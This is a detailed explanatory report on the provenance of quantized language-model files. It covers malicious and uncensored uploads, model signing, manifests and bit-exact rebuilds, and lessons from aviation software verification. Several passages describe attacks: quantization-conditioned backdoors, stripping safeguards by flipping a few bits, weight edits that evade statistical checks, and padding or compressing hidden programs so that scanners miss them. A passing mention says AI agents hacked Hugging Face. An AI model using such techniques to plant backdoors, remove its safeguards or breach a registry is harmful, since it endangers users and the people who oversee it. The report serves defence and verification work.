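A fault can also start with the developer and spread to every copy. According to Moonshot's changelog for Kimi K2, which Unsloth's card reproduces, the company fixed a chat template bug on 15 July 2025 that had broken tool calls in longer conversations. A GGUF file made before that date would contain the faulty template until its publisher replaced it. Even then, people who had already downloaded it would keep the old version and might never learn of the fix.

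### Files from less familiar accounts

Two conversions of Kimi K3 show that a little-known publisher can be more open than a famous one. They also show why people convert a model that is already 4-bit. VESSL AI, which publishes as vessl, converted the MXFP4 weights to 4-bit integers to make the model faster. The new version produced 17.9% more text per second on the same 16 processors.

The conversion keeps the number of bits but changes the values. Integers are evenly spaced, unlike MXFP4's numbers, and vessl's version shares each scale among 128 weights instead of 32. If the largest weight in a group is 6 and becomes the integer 7, one step is 6/7, or about 0.86. Weights of 1.5 and 2 then both round to two steps and come back as 1.71, so two weights that differed in Moonshot's model become identical.

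vessl tested the result on four capability benchmarks, using every question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, it scored 92.9% against Moonshot's published 93.5%. It also scored 1.3 points lower on a test of image understanding and 1.8 points lower on scientific coding. On a test of long documents it scored 7.3 points higher, which vessl warns readers not to treat as an improvement because it had not validated the AI judge. All four differences were within two standard errors, but this doesn't establish equivalence. On GPQA Diamond, two standard errors are 3.6 points, so the small measured drop is compatible with a true loss of about 4 points.

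The card's suggested launch command also sets the server's model name to "moonshotai/Kimi-K3", the name of the original. This lets existing software use the conversion without changes. But if a hosting company copied the command, its customers would see the original's name, with no sign that they were using a conversion.

QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* reduces the expert weights, which make up most of the model, to an average of 2.5 bits, so that Kimi K3 fits in the memory of one eight-processor server instead of two. QuantTrio lists the format used in each layer, publishes the conversion script, and explains that the conversion needed no sample text. It reports a normalized rounding error of 0.45 for the 2-bit parts, against 0.04 for the 4-bit parts, and warns that this does not measure accuracy on tasks. It claims no benchmark results and tells users to evaluate the model themselves.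 Users also have to install QuantTrio's modified version of vLLM, so they must trust its software as well as its weights.

| Model card | Publisher | Method disclosed | Scores for the compressed weights | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, MXFP4 | Moonshot AI, the developer | Format and training stage | More than 40 capability benchmarks | None |
| Kimi K2, GGUF | Unsloth, a known curator | Name of the method | None | None |
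| Kimi K3, 4-bit integers | vessl | Format of each part | Four capability benchmarks | None |
| Kimi K3, 2.5 bits | QuantTrio | Format of each layer, and the script | None | None |

Four cards are too few to represent each kind of publisher, but they show that a publisher's reputation is a poor guide to how much it discloses. Some uploaders do report refusal rates when a low rate is a selling point. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an account called Audnai that offers a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Audnai advertises that this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

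### Where the downloads go

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads over 30 days in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights. The other 198 came from 61 publishers, about three each on average, so popular files come from a fairly small group of accounts. None of the 198 recorded the full software environment used to build its file.

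Download counts vary widely between repositories. Unsloth's Kimi K2 repository had 20,835 downloads in a month, about a year after the model's release, while vessl's Kimi K3 conversion had 569. But repositories from obscure accounts can still attract users, as the five malicious ones discovered in November 2026 did.

At least four of those five advertised an uncensored model, judging by the names KIberblick lists. Developers rarely publish uncensored versions of their own models, so the advice to use the developer's file doesn't help people who want one. That may be one reason attackers chose this kind of model as bait.

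### What registries scan for

Registries mostly scan for files that could harm the computer that opens them. For years, Hugging Face has run antivirus software on uploads and inspected pickle files, an older format for weights that can execute code when loaded. It also searches for passwords and access keys uploaded by mistake. GGUF and safetensors files are much safer to load because the runtime reads their data without executing it.

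An attacker can still hide a program after the weights in a GGUF file, as the Mir2k account did. Düzgün explains that the safetensors loader prevents this by rejecting a file whose listed weights don't fill it exactly. In one of the two Mir2k files, about half a megabyte of filler followed the hidden program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software recognizes.

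Better malware scanning would catch more of these programs, but it would not test the model's behaviour. Antivirus software mainly compares a file with known malicious code, and no known pattern of bytes distinguishes the weights of a model that refuses harmful requests from those of one that complies. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a clean file without changing any weights, so any harmful behaviour stored in them would remain.

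Registries also have content policies. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access to systems or generate malicious code. It does not ban models simply for lacking safeguards, and in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models that uploaders had tagged "uncensored" or with similar terms. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had marketed for "offensive cyber", but models with similar descriptions remained. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why. A model's presence on the site therefore does not show that anyone has checked whether it refuses harmful requests.

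### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require anyone to use NVIDIA's hardware. Huang also wrote that NVIDIA's resources could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, but did not commit to testing quantized files.

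NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, or a way to hurt rivals.

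NVIDIA has also published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, including 4-bit conversions of other companies' models. If the deal closes, NVIDIA will own the registry and be a major source of quantized files on it. Any new rule about testing uploads would then apply to NVIDIA's own files as well as its competitors'.

### Four ways a file can go wrong

Honest mistakes are the most common problem, and a careful source helps with some of them. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, for example, a user who trusted Ollama's curated library over bartowski, an individual volunteer, would have got the worse file, because bartowski used an importance matrix. Qwen withholds quantization types that fail, which should also protect its users from badly damaged files. Neither practice would necessarily catch lost refusals like those Kadadekar found, and none of the cards in the table reports a test that would.

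Using trusted sources helps most against malicious uploaders. Someone who downloaded only from developers and established curators would have avoided all five malicious repositories. But users can easily mistake the source. One of the five was called "Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF". The account Mir2k uploaded the file, but the part after the slash probably refers to huihui-ai, a well-known publisher of uncensored models. Conversions often keep the original model's name, so a user has to check the account before the slash.

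Ollama users face a similar problem because the same registry holds both the official library and uploads from ordinary accounts. Official models have names without an account, such as "llama3.2". The malicious copy that KIberblick found there was "timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber", an upload from the account "timdedid". Anyone who had heard only that Ollama was a trusted source might have missed the difference.

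Advice to use trusted publishers can make things worse if someone steals a publisher's account. The thief can replace a popular file and use the publisher's reputation to spread it, so the most trusted accounts are also the most valuable to steal. Developers' accounts are as exposed as curators'. Users who have already tested a file can protect themselves by recording its hash and continuing to download that exact revision, but this doesn't protect people who first download the file after the theft. An intruder in the registry's systems might be able to alter files from many publishers at once. Stokel-Walker notes that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, so a breach of the registry is a realistic concern, although it would not necessarily allow an intruder to change models.

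None of these sources protects against a malicious developer. A user who downloads from the developer gets the poisoned model, and an honest curator who converts the checkpoint will pass the problem on. The same applies when a trusted curator converts a fine-tuned model from an unknown account, so the user has to trust whoever trained the model as well as whoever quantized it.

A natively 4-bit release lets testers and users run the same weights, so an attacker can't rely on harmful behavior that appears only after conversion. Converting the release again may restore that opportunity. In the example above, weights of 1.5 and 2 became the same integer, so two different 4-bit checkpoints can turn into the same converted model. Quantization-conditioned attacks exploit this property. The attacks described earlier began with higher-precision weights, which an attacker can adjust in much smaller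 steps. It is unclear whether a 4-bit checkpoint leaves enough room to adjust the weights for such an attack to work.

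## Signing, manifests and re-derivation: tying a quantized file to its source

Users would depend less on a publisher's reputation if they could check where a file came from. Suppose someone downloads a Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the uploader bartowski. They are relying on three claims: that bartowski published the file, that bartowski made it from Qwen's checkpoint, and that its weights are exactly what an honest quantization of that checkpoint produces. Proving the first claim would not establish the other two, because an uploader can put their own name on a file made from another model, or start from the right checkpoint and change a few weights.

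CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, sorts signed claims in a similar way. An integrity claim specifies a file's contents, a provenance claim describes the inputs and process behind it, and a property claim states a fact about the model, such as a benchmark score. Each ends with "as attested by identity A". The signature shows who made the claim, but the reader still has to decide whether to believe A, since a signed description of a process doesn't show that the signer followed it.

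### What a signature proves

Anyone can compute a file's hash, so a hash identifies the file but not its publisher. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who creates it by combining the hash with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the file or signed it with a different key.

A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format in which the publisher lists the hash of every file, including the configuration and tokenizer, and signs the whole list. An attacker who replaces only the tokenizer therefore invalidates the signature. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has used this format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

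Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign malicious files with it. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids such keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher logs in to prove their identity, and the service issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where a company can spot a model that a rogue insider has signed in its name. The log also prevents an attacker from giving different users different versions of the same model, according to Google (2025).

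Registries can make signing automatic. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's registry, in which the site signed each upload with the uploader's account identity. That would help someone who mistook Mir2k's malicious file for one of huihui-ai's, because the verified name would be Mir2k. But if a thief had taken over huihui-ai's account, the registry would sign the thief's uploads as huihui-ai's.

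The developer's signature on a 16-bit checkpoint also can't be used to verify a quantized version, such as a Q4_K_M file, because quantization changes the weights. CoSAI therefore says that whoever quantizes a model must sign the new version. But a dishonest quantizer can just as easily sign a tampered file, as Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the main study of this problem.

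### Records of what a file was made from

The simplest record of a quantized file's source is the base-model label on Hugging Face, where the uploader can name the model a repository derives from. The label helps people find the source, but it is only the uploader's claim. If the uploader quantized a fine-tuned model, the label may name that model's parent instead.

A bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components, is more detailed. CycloneDX, a widely used format for software, also covers AI models. An entry can name a model's ancestors and link to a description of how they were made. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* made version 1.7 of the format an official standard in December 2025. Much of the format is optional. For example, the documentation for SBoM, a software library for the format, recommends but does not require a model card in a model's entry. The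 G7's cybersecurity agencies published guidance on the minimum contents of such inventories in May 2026, according to Redwerk's *AIBOM Fields Explained*.

SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, instead has the platform that builds the software record how it did so. Its provenance format requires the settings that a user passes to the platform. Settings that the platform chooses itself are optional, even though, according to the specification, other people may need them to reproduce the build. The list of files used in the build, with their hashes, is complete only on a "best effort" basis. So a record of a quantization might have to include the name of the importance matrix but not its hash, and it could leave out the compiler settings. SLSA version 1.2 recommends this provenance format but doesn't require it.

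*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed records covering a model's life from its training data to its individual answers, with quantization as one optional stage. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which accepts drafts from anyone and has not adopted this one. At the quantization stage, the quantizer signs a record containing the hashes of the original and quantized weights, the quantization method, the name and hash of the tool, and the rounding error in each layer. Under the proposal, users should reject a file whose errors exceed a set limit.

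The draft's March 2026 version has no field for the importance matrix. The tool's hash identifies one compiled program, but someone with a different computer can't use it to work out how to compile an equivalent one. Liu and Tsai also examined the draft's August version, CycloneDX and the OMS format, and found that none requires a publisher to link the importance matrix to the file made with it, or to describe the build environment. They note that SLSA has places for both and suggest a version of its rules that makes both mandatory.

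The table shows how far each method supports the three claims. Its last row describes re-derivation, which means repeating the quantization and checking that the result matches the published file bit for bit.

| Method | Who published the file | What it was made from | Whether it is the faithful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No | No | No |
| Model signature | Yes | No | No |
| Base-model label | No | Only the uploader's word | No |
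| Signed bill of materials | Yes, if the publisher signed it | Only the signer's word | No |
| SLSA provenance | Identifies the build platform | As the platform recorded it | Only if the user trusts the platform |
| Re-derivation | No | Yes | Yes |

### The inputs that determine a GGUF file

To repeat a quantization, a checker needs everything that affected the result. Liu and Tsai write the quantized file as

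Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the quantization process and the other letters are its inputs.

| Symbol | Input | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| W | Weights | The full-precision GGUF file that goes into the quantizer |
| θ | Recipe | The precision used for each tensor |
| C | Calibration data | The importance matrix, if the quantizer used one |
| M | Other contents | The tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
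| E | Build environment | The llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and floating-point settings |

A tensor is one of the arrays of numbers that make up the model, such as a weight matrix. A developer's signature fixes at most W. The other four inputs can still vary, so one signed checkpoint can produce many different Q4_K_M files.

Someone has to convert the developer's checkpoint to GGUF to produce W, the quantizer's input. Liu and Tsai tested this conversion for one repository and reproduced the published 16-bit file exactly from Qwen's original release. For that model, at least, a checker could trace W back to the developer.

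### What popular repositories record

Liu and Tsai then checked whether the 198 popular GGUF repositories in their sample disclosed enough for re-derivation. They read the header of one file from each repository and searched every model card. To pass, a repository needed available full-precision weights, any importance matrix used, the quantizer version and a record of the build environment. None of the 198 passed.

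The file format partly explains this result. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so publishers would have to describe it elsewhere, and hardly any do. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp release, 18 of them because two publishers include it in their standard text. No card gave the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point setting used for quantization. Sixty cards mentioned platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model.

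The source files were much easier to find, with both the full-precision weights and any importance matrix publicly available for 148 repositories (75%). That figure is an upper limit because the weights could come from whatever base model the uploader named. Requiring a full-precision GGUF file in the repository itself would lower the number to 111.

The zero therefore measures what publishers record. At least three of the 198 files can still be reproduced by trying one plausible build environment after another, and a match is convincing however many attempts it took. If nothing matches, the checker can't tell whether the publisher tampered with the file or used an environment that the checker didn't try.

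### Rebuilding eight published files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files that bartowski had made from four Qwen models. Bartowski discloses more than most uploaders, including the full-precision GGUF, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai used a Linux machine with an x86 processor (the kind in most PCs) and an Apple machine with an arm64 processor. The table shows how many tensors matched the published file exactly.

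| File | Tensors | x86, from the model card | x86, with the recipe | arm64, with the recipe | arm64, with the recipe and a compiler setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
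| Qwen3.5 2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

With only the information on the model card, one of the eight files matched completely. The first missing detail was the quantization recipe. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski kept some tensors at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8 instead of using llama.cpp's standard mix of precisions, but the card gives only the label "Q4_K_M". The researchers copied the recipe from the published file's header, which lists the type of every tensor. The other missing detail was a compiler setting, which made a difference only on the arm64 machine. With both details, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64.

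Two of the arm64 failures are harmless. Each involves a single tensor containing blocks of zeros, which the two processors store as different integers that represent the same values. The models would behave identically, but the files would have different hashes.

None of the six configurations that the researchers tried reproduced the Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5 7B. The file came from an older llama.cpp release that, by default, tailored the quantization code to the processor of the computer compiling it. *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025) added an option to turn this tailoring off, so that people who compile llama.cpp on different machines get the same program. The llama.cpp maintainers accepted the change, but the same program may still write different quantized files on different types of processor.

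The recipe mattered beyond these eight files. The researchers reproduced none of Bartowski's 23 quantization types of Qwen3.5 0.8B from the type name alone, but all 23 once they had the recipes. They also reproduced both files they tried from an IBM Granite model. All these files come from one unusually open uploader, though, so the success rate is weak evidence about other people's files.

The importance matrix was harder to reproduce than the quantization. The researchers recomputed it by running the model on the sample text linked from Bartowski's card. The token counts matched in all 186 entries, but none of the importance values did. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the Q4_K_M file. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a file must therefore supply the matrix itself, not just the sample text.

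### Why honest rebuilds differ

Liu and Tsai found that the same compiled program on the same machine always produced the same file in ten repeats of each of 16 configurations. The files differed only when they compiled llama.cpp for another kind of processor.

The cause is the way processors calculate a × b + c. Some multiply, round the product, add c and round again. Others can do it in one step and round only at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. In two steps, the computer rounds this to 5.61 and gets 0.01. In one step, it gets 0.0088. When a compiler merges the two steps, programmers call it floating-point contraction. On the tested machines, the default compiler settings merged the steps on arm64 but not on x86.

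Rounding to 4 bits would normally erase such a small difference. But the K types search for each block's best scale by comparing the errors that different scales would cause. When two scales are almost equally good, the tiny difference decides between them, and a different scale can change the integers stored for the whole block. With default settings, the two machines produced different files for all three tested types that use this search, and identical files for Q8_0, which doesn't use it.

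The compiler setting "-ffp-contract=off" fixes this by keeping the two steps separate. With it, the two machines produced identical files for all four types. The developer theadamdanielsson had already identified the cause and, in July 2026, proposed making the setting llama.cpp's default. The project had not adopted the proposal by September 2026.

The setting seems to have almost no effect on quality. In a test on Qwen2.5 1.5B at Q4_K_M, perplexity was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, an increase of 0.06%. The standard error was 0.005, nearly as large as the difference, so the true effect may be zero. Only 0.22% of the weights differed between the two versions, mostly by very little. Nobody has tested whether the setting changes refusals, but there is no obvious reason to expect a version compiled without it to be safer.

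Liu and Tsai show why accepting near matches would be risky, even though honest rebuilds differ so little. They altered the stored integers of randomly chosen weights by one step each, the smallest possible change, and tried to distinguish the result from an honest rebuild. Most of these changes were about 20 times larger than the differences between honest rebuilds, so a simple statistical test could detect them once enough weights had changed. But a checker who didn't know the build environment had to allow for more honest variation, and about two million altered weights could then go unnoticed in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

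A deliberate attacker needs far fewer changes. The researchers got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making tiny changes to the numbers that represent a single token, and none of their statistics detected this. The attack failed on one of three prompts. Comparing hashes would have detected the changes every time, because changing even one stored integer changes the hash.

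### A protocol for checking files

Software developers already rely on exact comparison. When the Linux distribution Debian publishes a program, other people can compile the source code and check that they get the same bytes. In Debian's continuous tests, over 96% of packages in one release come out identical even when the testers deliberately vary the environment. Liu and Tsai propose a similar system for quantized models.

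1. The person who quantizes the model compiles llama.cpp with contraction turned off. They then publish the file with a signed manifest, which gives the hashes of the full-precision weights and the importance matrix, the recipe, the other contents such as the chat template, and the build environment.
2. Independent rebuilders download these inputs, check their hashes, repeat the quantization and compare their result with the published file.
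3. Each rebuilder signs a report of a match or mismatch and adds it to a public log. Nobody can delete entries from the log, so a publisher cannot quietly remove a bad report.
4. A user looks up the file's hash in the log and reads the reports, without having to quantize anything.

One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a tampered file. If rebuilders disagree, anyone can settle the dispute by repeating the quantization. llama.cpp quantizes on an ordinary processor, so a rebuilder doesn't need expensive graphics hardware. The tool ggufpacker already packages the inputs for GGUF files and verifies them on several machines, but only for files whose makers recorded those inputs.

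Rebuilders would also have to compare more than the weights. In the trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's path on the publisher's computer into the file, so the hash of the whole file differs even when every weight matches. They took the tokenizer and chat template from the published file. That comparison would miss a malicious instruction in the template or, as in the Mir2k files, a program hidden after the weights. The protocol therefore needs a standard way to remove or replace the path, so that rebuilders can compare everything else in the file byte for byte.

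### Checking only part of a file

A user who doesn't want to rely on rebuilders might re-derive a random sample of a file instead of all of it. This works badly if the attacker has changed only a few weights. If a user checks a share f of the blocks and m of them have been altered, the chance of missing every altered block is approximately

(1 − f)ᵐ

Qwen2.5 1.5B stores about 1.1 billion weights in the Q4_K format, in 4.3 million super-blocks of 256 weights each. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of these blocks, and the user checks a random fraction f of them all. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, the user needs (1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259, or about 1.1 million blocks.

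| Altered blocks | Share to check for a 95% chance of detection | Blocks to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4.1 million |
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 million |
| 25 | 11% | 490,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 130,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 13,000 |

An attacker could realistically make only a few changes. Liu and Tsai cite PrisonBreak, an attack that removes a language model's safeguards by flipping at most 25 bits. Sampling also saves less work than the table suggests. To check a block, the user needs the block's original weights and proof that they are genuine. If the manifest gives only one hash for the whole full-precision file, the user has to download that file to verify the weights. The researchers therefore recommend re-deriving the complete file whenever possible.

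### Faithful copies of bad models

Re-derivation detects a dishonest quantizer who starts from a harmless checkpoint, but it can't detect a malicious checkpoint like those Egashira and colleagues prepared. Every honest rebuilder will produce the same harmful file and report a match, and users could misread a log full of matches as evidence of safety. Sharif lists this attack among the threats that the IETF draft addresses, but the draft's check on rounding errors would probably miss it. In attacks that keep each weight within its rounding interval, every weight rounds in the ordinary way, so the errors look normal. The draft's record would still correctly link the harmful file to its source, and that link could help investigators find other copies.

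A file can also match its source and still not work, like the five Ollama files that Patodiya rebuilt. Re-derivation would likewise reproduce a copy that had lost most of its refusals.

The publisher also chooses the importance matrix and the recipe, and the recipe might store sensitive tensors at low precision. A manifest identifies both so that others can examine them, but rebuilding the file doesn't show whether they were good choices.

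The evidence also does not cover AWQ and GPTQ, the methods with the largest refusal losses in Kadadekar's study. Liu and Tsai did not test them, and people usually run them on graphics processors, where the order of calculations can vary. If exact rebuilds are impossible, secure hardware could instead sign a statement that an approved program had quantized a particular checkpoint, though a malicious checkpoint would still pass.

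Deterministic quantization could help safety testing mainly by reducing the number of different files. At present, two honest uploaders who use the same checkpoint, recipe and importance matrix can produce different Q4_K_M files because their computers differ. If their files were identical, one safety test would cover both. An evaluator could publish the result as one of CoSAI's signed property claims, giving the file's hash, the refusal rate, and the runtime and settings used in the test. Anyone who had downloaded the same file, from any account, could then find the result.

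## What object-code verification in aviation suggests for quantized models

A manifest can show which checkpoint a quantized file came from, but not whether the checkpoint's safety results apply to the file. Aircraft engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into object code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Engineers do much of their checking on the source code, but the aircraft runs the object code. Verified Systems International's *RTT-STO Product Whitepaper* explains that results obtained on the source code are valid only if the source and object code are consistent.

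The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US organization RTCA published in 2011. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept it as a way to show that software is safe enough to fly.

### Testing the program that flies

DO-178C requires engineers to test the executable object code, the finished program that goes into the aircraft. They write the tests from the software's requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs. They can run many of the tests on an ordinary computer, but the standard also calls for selected tests on the target computer, the type installed in the aircraft, because some errors appear only there. MathWorks' *Qualified Software Testing* describes tools for both kinds of testing, with the target tests running on a circuit board that carries the target processor.

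Passing these tests makes a compiler acceptable only for the product in question. If the team later changes the compiler's version or options, the earlier results may no longer be valid, and the team needs a plan for rechecking the program.

Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code ran during the tests. The requirements depend on how much harm a failure could do. The table combines the standard's four main levels with the coverage rules in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

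| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Extra check of code the compiler adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself | Yes |
| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision | No |
| C | Major | Every statement | No |
| D | Minor | No coverage rule | No |

Suppose an alarm sounds when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level A, the tests must show that changing the height alone can switch the alarm on or off, and so can changing the wheel position alone. High coverage doesn't mean that the program works, because tests can run all the code and still fail. Rapita Systems' *Coverage vs. Correctness* points out that coverage could reach 100% even if every test failed. Coverage is useful because it reveals code that no test has reached.

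### Code that the compiler adds

Engineers may measure coverage on the source code, but a compiler sometimes adds instructions that have no counterpart there. Suppose a program stores ten speed limits in a table, numbered 0 to 9, and the programmer writes a single statement to read entry i. In some languages the compiler adds a check that the entry exists, so the object code does this:

```
if i is below 0 or above 9, go to the error routine
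read entry i
```

A test with i = 4 runs the only statement in the source code, so source coverage is 100%, but the jump to the error routine has never run. If a compiler fault had put 10 in the check instead of 9, a request for entry 10 would read whatever came next in memory, and source coverage would still be 100%.

According to Rapita Systems, DO-178C requires additional verification at level A for any code that engineers can't trace directly to source statements. The previous version, DO-178B, already required this, but *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) lists it among the "hidden objectives" that DO-178B did not set out separately.

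CAST, a group of aviation regulators from several continents, explained how to meet the requirement in its 2002 paper CAST-12. LDRA, a maker of testing tools, notes that the paper is now defunct, but the approach is still in use. Engineers identify the code that the compiler added and then verify it. For a table check like the one above, LDRA's *Object Code Verification* says that they need to confirm, by review, analysis or testing, that the limits match the table and that the code compares the right variable with them. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* applies CAST-12's approach to the output of one compiler, and names the exact version because another version might add different code.

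### Relying on the tool or checking its output

To use a tool's output without checking it, a team can qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it is reliable enough for the job. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, defines five levels of qualification. A tool that generates level A code needs the strictest, which takes about as much work as developing level A software. Teams rarely qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes the same principle for AI tools in aviation. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it needs qualification if people rely on unverified outputs for safety.

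Qualifying llama-quantize would show that it rounds weights as its designers intended, but not that the resulting model works. When Patodiya rebuilt five of Ollama's failed files, the tool worked as designed, and the models still couldn't write code.

A mathematical proof can give stronger evidence about a compiler than testing. Xavier Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that if the source program's behaviour is well defined, the compiled program will do only what the source allows. The proof covers every program CompCert compiles. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Yang and colleagues, describes feeding randomly generated programs to many compilers and finding more than 325 bugs. After about six processor-years of testing CompCert, they found errors in its unproved parts but none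 in the proved ones.

Another option is to leave the compiler unchanged and prove that each of its outputs is correct, which is called translation validation. Sewell, Myreen and Klein used it on seL4, the core of an operating system, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013). Earlier work had proved that about 9,500 lines of seL4's source code met a specification. The researchers compiled this code with gcc, an ordinary compiler, and used largely automatic proof tools to show that the object code matched the source. They left out some routines written in assembly language. Anyone who recompiles the program has to repeat the check, but doesn't have to trust the compiler.

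For a quantized model, the equivalent would be a proof that its outputs stay within some tolerance of the original's. One layer is enough to show why this is hard. Suppose the layer adds up 4,096 products, each a weight multiplied by an input of 1 or −1. With a step of 0.04, rounding moves each weight by at most 0.02, so the sum could change by up to

4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 82

If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the typical change is much smaller:

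(0.04 / √12) × √4,096 ≈ 0.74

With weights spread evenly between −0.28 and 0.28, the sum itself would typically be around 10. The guaranteed limit is therefore useless even though the typical error is modest, and the limit can grow through a language model's dozens of layers. An evaluator can't safely rely on the typical error for an untrusted checkpoint either, because an attacker can choose weights whose rounding errors all go in the same direction.

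Proof tools can find tighter limits by considering one input and its close neighbours at a time. But EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning observed that such methods appeared to be limited to these local checks. Nearly all the prompts a chatbot might receive would remain unchecked.

### An attack inside the compiler

Ken Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that a compiler can plant an attack in a program whose source code is clean. He changed a compiler to recognize the program that checks passwords and add a secret password to it. The altered compiler also recognized its own source code and added both changes to any new compiler built from it. An attacker could then delete the changes from the source. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the altered one would still carry the attack.

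David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling to detect this attack and described it fully in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose a publisher says it built compiler A by compiling A's source code with A itself. To check that claim, a tester needs a second compiler, B, that is unlikely to contain the same attack.

1. The tester compiles A's source code with B. The result contains different instructions from the published A, but it should do the same job.
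2. The tester uses this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. The tester compares the result with the published A, bit for bit.

If the published A is unaltered and compilation is deterministic, the files match, because two working builds of the same compiler turn the same source into the same output. An altered A does not match, unless B contains an attack that produces the same alteration. Wheeler used this method to check gcc, with an Intel compiler as B.

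A tampered copy of llama-quantize could similarly change the weights in every file it made. Independent rebuilders with clean copies would notice the difference. But in the system Liu and Tsai propose, they would all compile llama.cpp's source code, so a malicious change that the project had accepted would affect every rebuild. A second quantizer, written independently, would remove this weakness, but it would have to reproduce every rounding decision exactly, including those in the K types' search for the best scales.

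Neither check would stop a quantization-conditioned attack, which uses an untampered quantizer on a malicious checkpoint. Diverse double-compiling shows that a compiler matches its source code, which people can then read for signs of an attack. People can't read a checkpoint's weights this way, so knowing that a quantized file matches its checkpoint is much less reassuring.

### European guidance on the model that runs

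European regulators have already applied the distinction between source code and object code to machine learning. Software engineers often draw development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. A 2020 study for EASA turned this into a W, which separates training and testing the model from converting it for the aircraft and testing it again. EASA calls the converted version the inference model.

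The detailed objectives are in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. Under one of them, LM-06, an applicant (the company seeking approval) should document changes such as quantization and assess how they affect the model's behaviour. Several others are easy to adapt into steps for a quantized language model.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Step for a quantized language model |
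|---|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Set tolerances for differences between the two models' outputs | Choose an equivalence margin before testing |
| IMP-04 | Identify and validate each conversion, and identify the tools and hardware it needs | Record and test the conversion to GGUF and the quantization |
| IMP-06 | Verify that the model has kept its defined properties | Test refusals and other safety behaviour directly |
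| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training and verification platforms | Compare the runtimes and hardware |
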